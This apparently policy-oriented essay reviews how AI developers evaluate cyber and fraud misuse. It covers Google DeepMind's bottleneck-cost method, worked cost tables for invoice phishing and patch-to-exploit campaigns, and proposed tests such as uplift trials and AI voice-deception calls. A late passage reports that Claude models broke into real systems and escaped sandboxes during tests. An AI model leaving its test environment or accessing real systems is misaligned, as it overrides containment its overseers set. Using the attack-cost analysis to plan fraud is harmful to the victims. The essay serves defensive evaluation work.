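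OpenAI's legal framework covers "harmful manipulation" but calls its approach exploratory. It says that many of these risks, such as influence operations, are best addressed by monitoring after release rather than by tests before it. This makes sense for influence operations, because OpenAI found that the popularity of the accounts that posted AI-written propaganda mattered more than the use of AI, and a test before release can't measure popularity. The argument is weaker for fraud in which one caller deceives one victim, because researchers can test that before release. OpenAI also can't monitor a scammer who runs someone else's open model.

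Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI's decision. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way likely to cause severe harm. Google also calls this exploratory. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 include malicious influence campaigns, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists under agentic safety, separately from cyber.

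The cyber tests have no human target, and the manipulation tiers are mainly about public opinion or severe harm, so a criminal who uses AI to trick an accounts clerk can fall outside both. The best evidence on phishing has come from university researchers such as Heiding and Czybik.

### Google DeepMind's method

Rodriguez and colleagues propose a four-stage method meant to connect tests to real attacks. It follows the cost of a typical basket of attacks as AI improves, which they compare to the way statisticians measure inflation by following the price of a typical basket of goods.

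The first step is to choose which attacks to evaluate. The team analysed more than 12,000 instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of major incidents. They chose seven types of attack chain that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, SQL injection, zero-day attacks, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run harmful code in visitors' browsers. None of the seven is specifically about stolen credentials or unpatched software, although both are among the most common ways attackers get in. Some of the skills the team tested, such as using valid accounts, are relevant to them.

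The second stage is to find the bottlenecks. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the working days and expenses that a Google expert of median skill, working without AI, would need for each phase of repeating 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. The researchers converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost. *Weaponization*, which means preparing the malicious program or exploit, was a bottleneck in nine attacks and made up 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and made up 19%.

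These figures describe unusual attacks and an unusual attacker, because the team picked the 13 cases for their exceptional impact. An affiliate of a ransomware gang doesn't prepare anything like Stuxnet. One case can also dominate an average, as the SolarWinds espionage campaign does for the last phase of an attack, when the intruder does what they came for. That phase cost $525,000 on average with SolarWinds included and $16,500 without it.

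The third stage is to design tests that measure how much easier AI makes it to overcome each bottleneck. The tests should record how long the AI takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. The fourth stage is to run the tests and combine the results into a score for each model.

The researchers' own trial measured only solve rates, so they had to judge what the results meant for attackers' costs. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished puzzles and allowed it 30 commands on each. It solved 11, including four of the 28 medium puzzles and one of the 12 hard ones. The model did best at avoiding detection, with a 40% success rate, and worst at exploiting flaws, with about 6%. The researchers concluded that tests tend to overlook evasion and staying inside a network, where AI showed significant potential. Current models are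 far stronger, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the method still applies.

### The method on a phishing campaign

Suppose a fraudster wants to send false invoices to 100 accounts clerks. In Heiding and colleagues' trial, researching a person by hand took about 23 minutes and writing the email another ten. The other figures in this table are invented.

| Step | Hours by hand | AI researches and writes | AI also handles most replies |
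|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the clerks | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing the emails | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Sending them past filters | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Answering questions and calls | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Moving the money | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 30 |

By the 10% rule, every step except sending is a bottleneck at the start. Once AI has taken over research and writing, sending makes up 11% of the remaining work and becomes a bottleneck too, so evaluators have to measure bottlenecks again whenever models improve. A developer would learn little from another test of email writing, because AI already does that step for a few cents. Testing whether AI can answer a suspicious clerk's phone call would be more useful, since automating that step could save attackers another 15 hours. After that, two-thirds of the remaining work would be moving the money, which banks may be better able to deal with than AI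 developers.

Rodriguez and colleagues' list of phishing bottlenecks covers gathering information, creating the malicious file or link, and delivering it, but not the conversation or payment that follow. Their method could include those steps if the attack chain extended to the point where the criminal profits.

### The method on a patch-to-attack campaign

Suppose a gang wants to exploit a newly patched flaw. It spends 15 hours using the update to locate the flaw, 60 hours writing and testing an exploit, and five hours finding companies that still run the old version. After breaking in, it spends 40 hours on each victim.

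A campaign against one victim takes 120 hours, half of which go to writing the exploit. With 20 victims, the campaign takes 880 hours and the exploit accounts for only 7% of them. Under the 10% rule, exploit writing is a bottleneck only for attackers with up to 13 victims. Evaluations would therefore need different tests for a spy with one target and a gang with many, even if both use the same flaw. For the gang, the important test is whether a model can do the work after entry.

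A test of this campaign has to measure elapsed time as well as labour hours. An exploit that takes 60 hours to write is ready after a week and a half of normal work, by which time some owners have installed the patch. An AI that writes it overnight saves 60 hours of labour and also leaves the gang more victims to choose from.

### The case for testing common attacks

People who want to shift effort towards common attacks can point out that CISA, the FBI, Google and Anthropic all found attackers using AI mostly on familiar weaknesses. Jon Abbott of the security company ThreatAware made a similar point about defence when OpenAI warned of stronger models. *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes him saying the best defence would still be "nailing the fundamentals first". If companies should spend their money there, it helps them to know which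 fundamentals AI is putting under most pressure.

It is also hard to judge how dangerous a model is from high scores on flaw-finding tests. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Two models with equal scores may still differ in how much they help an attacker, for example because one refuses more or costs less.

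### The case against, and replies

The main objection is that pre-release tests exist to catch rare and severe harms. Threat-intelligence reports already show what ordinary criminals do, but an AI-run attack that shuts down a country's hospitals has to be prevented the first time. On this view, developers should spend their limited testing time on attacks of that kind.

This argument is strong but not decisive. If a new model doubled the yearly chance of an attack causing $50 billion in losses from 1% to 2%, it would add $500 million a year in expected losses. If it increased the AI-related fraud reported to the FBI by half, it would add about $450 million. The amounts are similar, though nobody knows the real chance of the rare attack. These figures also leave out deaths, which a severe attack on hospitals or power supplies could cause. But common weaknesses can also lead to severe harm.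 ARTEX users reached more than 2,250 customers through one backup supplier, with no reported use of a new kind of attack.

Another objection is that attackers' observed use of AI lags behind its capability by months, so tests modelled on last year's cases will always be out of date. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. If so, an ability that only a few trusted companies have today could be widely available before the next annual breach report. IAPS also worries that defenders won't be able to patch flaws as fast as AI finds them.

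The lag is a good reason to test what attackers aren't doing yet, but those tests don't have to be about zero-days. The NCSC failed to foresee how useful AI would be for lateral movement, an ordinary part of almost every large intrusion. Testing AI on lateral movement in 2024 would have covered both a future use of AI and a common attack path. Live phone calls by AI may be a similar case now.

A third objection is that a developer can do little with the results. If one company's model refuses to write scams, a fraudster can use another that complies, as Heiding and Lermen's tests showed. Google's framework accounts for this by treating the added risk as probably low when equally capable public models have few safeguards. By contrast, withholding a model that is uniquely good at finding zero-days can give defenders more time.

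That argument holds for release decisions, but others could use the results. For example, a bank could stop relying on voice checks if it learned that AI callers get past them. Government institutes are better placed than developers to run such tests, since they can compare many companies' models and advise the public. Developers should probably keep using tests of severe attacks for their thresholds, and test common attacks with the effort they now spend on puzzles that their best models already solve. The candidate tests below differ a lot in what they would add.

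### Uplift trials with novices and professionals

A randomised trial comes closest to measuring uplift directly. A good trial would compare a group using the new model with two others, one without any AI and one with a cheap open model. The first comparison would show the total effect of AI, which is what Google's threshold refers to, and the second would show what the new model adds to the tools attackers already have.

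If 20% of novices can complete a simulated intrusion without the new model and 40% can with it, a trial needs about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $30 an hour for a 40-hour week, three groups of that size would cost $288,000 in wages. Professionals at $150 an hour would cost $1.44 million, although a trial could use fewer of them if each did some tasks with the model and some without. Time saved would be the useful measure for professionals, since most would finish an easy intrusion without the model.

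The main problem with these trials is that they are slow. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June, then Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 in November. The results of a three-month trial would often describe a model that Anthropic had already replaced. A trial would also teach some people how to break into networks, so the organisers would have to screen the novices. One or two trials a year could still show whether cheaper tests predict what people can do.

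### Cost per successful intrusion

Testers could also estimate the price of breaking in:

cost per successful intrusion = (model fees + operator's time per attempt) ÷ success rate

Suppose a strong model costs $50 an attempt, a cheap one costs $2, and the operator spends $10 worth of time on each attempt. Against weakly protected companies, the strong model always succeeds and the cheap one succeeds a quarter of the time, so an intrusion costs $60 with the strong model and $48 with the cheap one. Against well-protected companies, the cheap model might never succeed, while an intrusion with the strong one still costs $60 if it always succeeds. Measuring the cost per intrusion would help explain why most ARTEX users were content with cheap models, and would show when smaller victims become worth attacking.

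The accuracy of an estimate of what a successful attack costs depends on how well testers choose the simulated targets. A low success rate also takes many attempts to measure, because a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts may well fail 100 times in a row. The estimate would leave out the cost of collecting and laundering money, and falling prices would soon make it out of date. Publishing estimates for each model could help criminals choose which one to use, so testers might give exact figures only to governments and developers.

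### Speed from patch to exploit

One version of *CyberGym* already gives the model the patch as well as the flaw, to imitate attackers who study updates. Testers could extend this by measuring the time from a patch's release to the model's first working exploit. They would need patches released after the model's training, because the model may have read other people's exploits for older ones. The most useful result would be the share of patches for which the model can build an exploit within a day, a week and a month. A company could compare that with how long it takes to install updates.

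Building a working copy of each program would cost far more than the model fees. *CyberGym-E2E* found that many old flaws came from software environments so dated that current agents couldn't run in them without extra work. If a specialist needed two days for each copy, 50 patches would take 100 working days. New patches should be easier to set up, but testing them is riskier because the testers would end up with working exploits for flaws that many organisations hadn't yet fixed. They would have to guard those exploits like any other dangerous code.

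### Live voice deception

In one test, a company would agree to let researchers phone its help desk and ask for password resets. An AI would make some of the calls and experienced human testers would make the others, all using the same story. The test would show whether AI can replace the fluent, confident callers that these attacks depend on. An AI that succeeds half as often as a person but can make 1,000 calls at once could still do more damage. Separate calls using a cloned voice would show how much cloning adds.

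A few hundred calls would cost far less than a large hacking trial. The difficulties are mainly ethical and legal. Staff can't know which calls are tests, some will feel humiliated, and researchers need a person's consent to clone their voice. Researchers would also have to tell staff afterwards and make sure managers didn't punish anyone who was fooled. Tests on elderly people or bank customers would raise harder questions, although these groups are more often the victims of such calls.

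### Work against active defenders

AISI's tests had no defenders. Testers could run the same simulated attack with a security team on duty, and record how often the team stops it and how far the intruder has got by then. They could also run it at night with nobody on duty. The difference between the two results would show smaller companies how much they gain from automatic defences.

Four security staff at $100 an hour, on duty for 12 six-hour runs, would cost $28,800. If they know a test is happening, they will be more alert than usual, so the results could make defences look better than they are. The tests could also harm outsiders. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from very low to low, partly because Claude models had broken into real systems during cyber tests. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved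 Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the newest version is less inclined to leave its test environment. Even so, any test that rewards a model for evading guards needs a network with no outside connection.

### Feeding misuse data back into tests

Every large developer already has examples of what attackers ask for. Every few months, a developer could sample its banned accounts, turn their requests into test tasks, and run new models on them before release. Anthropic's 832 accounts, for example, would supply many tasks in disguising files and collecting data. If the old model completed 30% of such tasks and the new one 60%, the developer would know that the new model would help its existing abusers much more, even if neither model was near a threshold for severe risk.

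Google says in its framework that it tries to learn from monitoring after release, and Rodriguez and colleagues started from observed misuse. Replaying attackers' recorded requests would take little enough work to do for every model. But the records contain victims' stolen data, which the developer would have to remove first. They also come only from attackers who got caught, so the tests would miss the kinds of misuse that the developer fails to detect. The developer could reduce that problem by exchanging task descriptions with rivals and with investigators who see the victims' side. It would still need other tests for methods that no attacker has tried.
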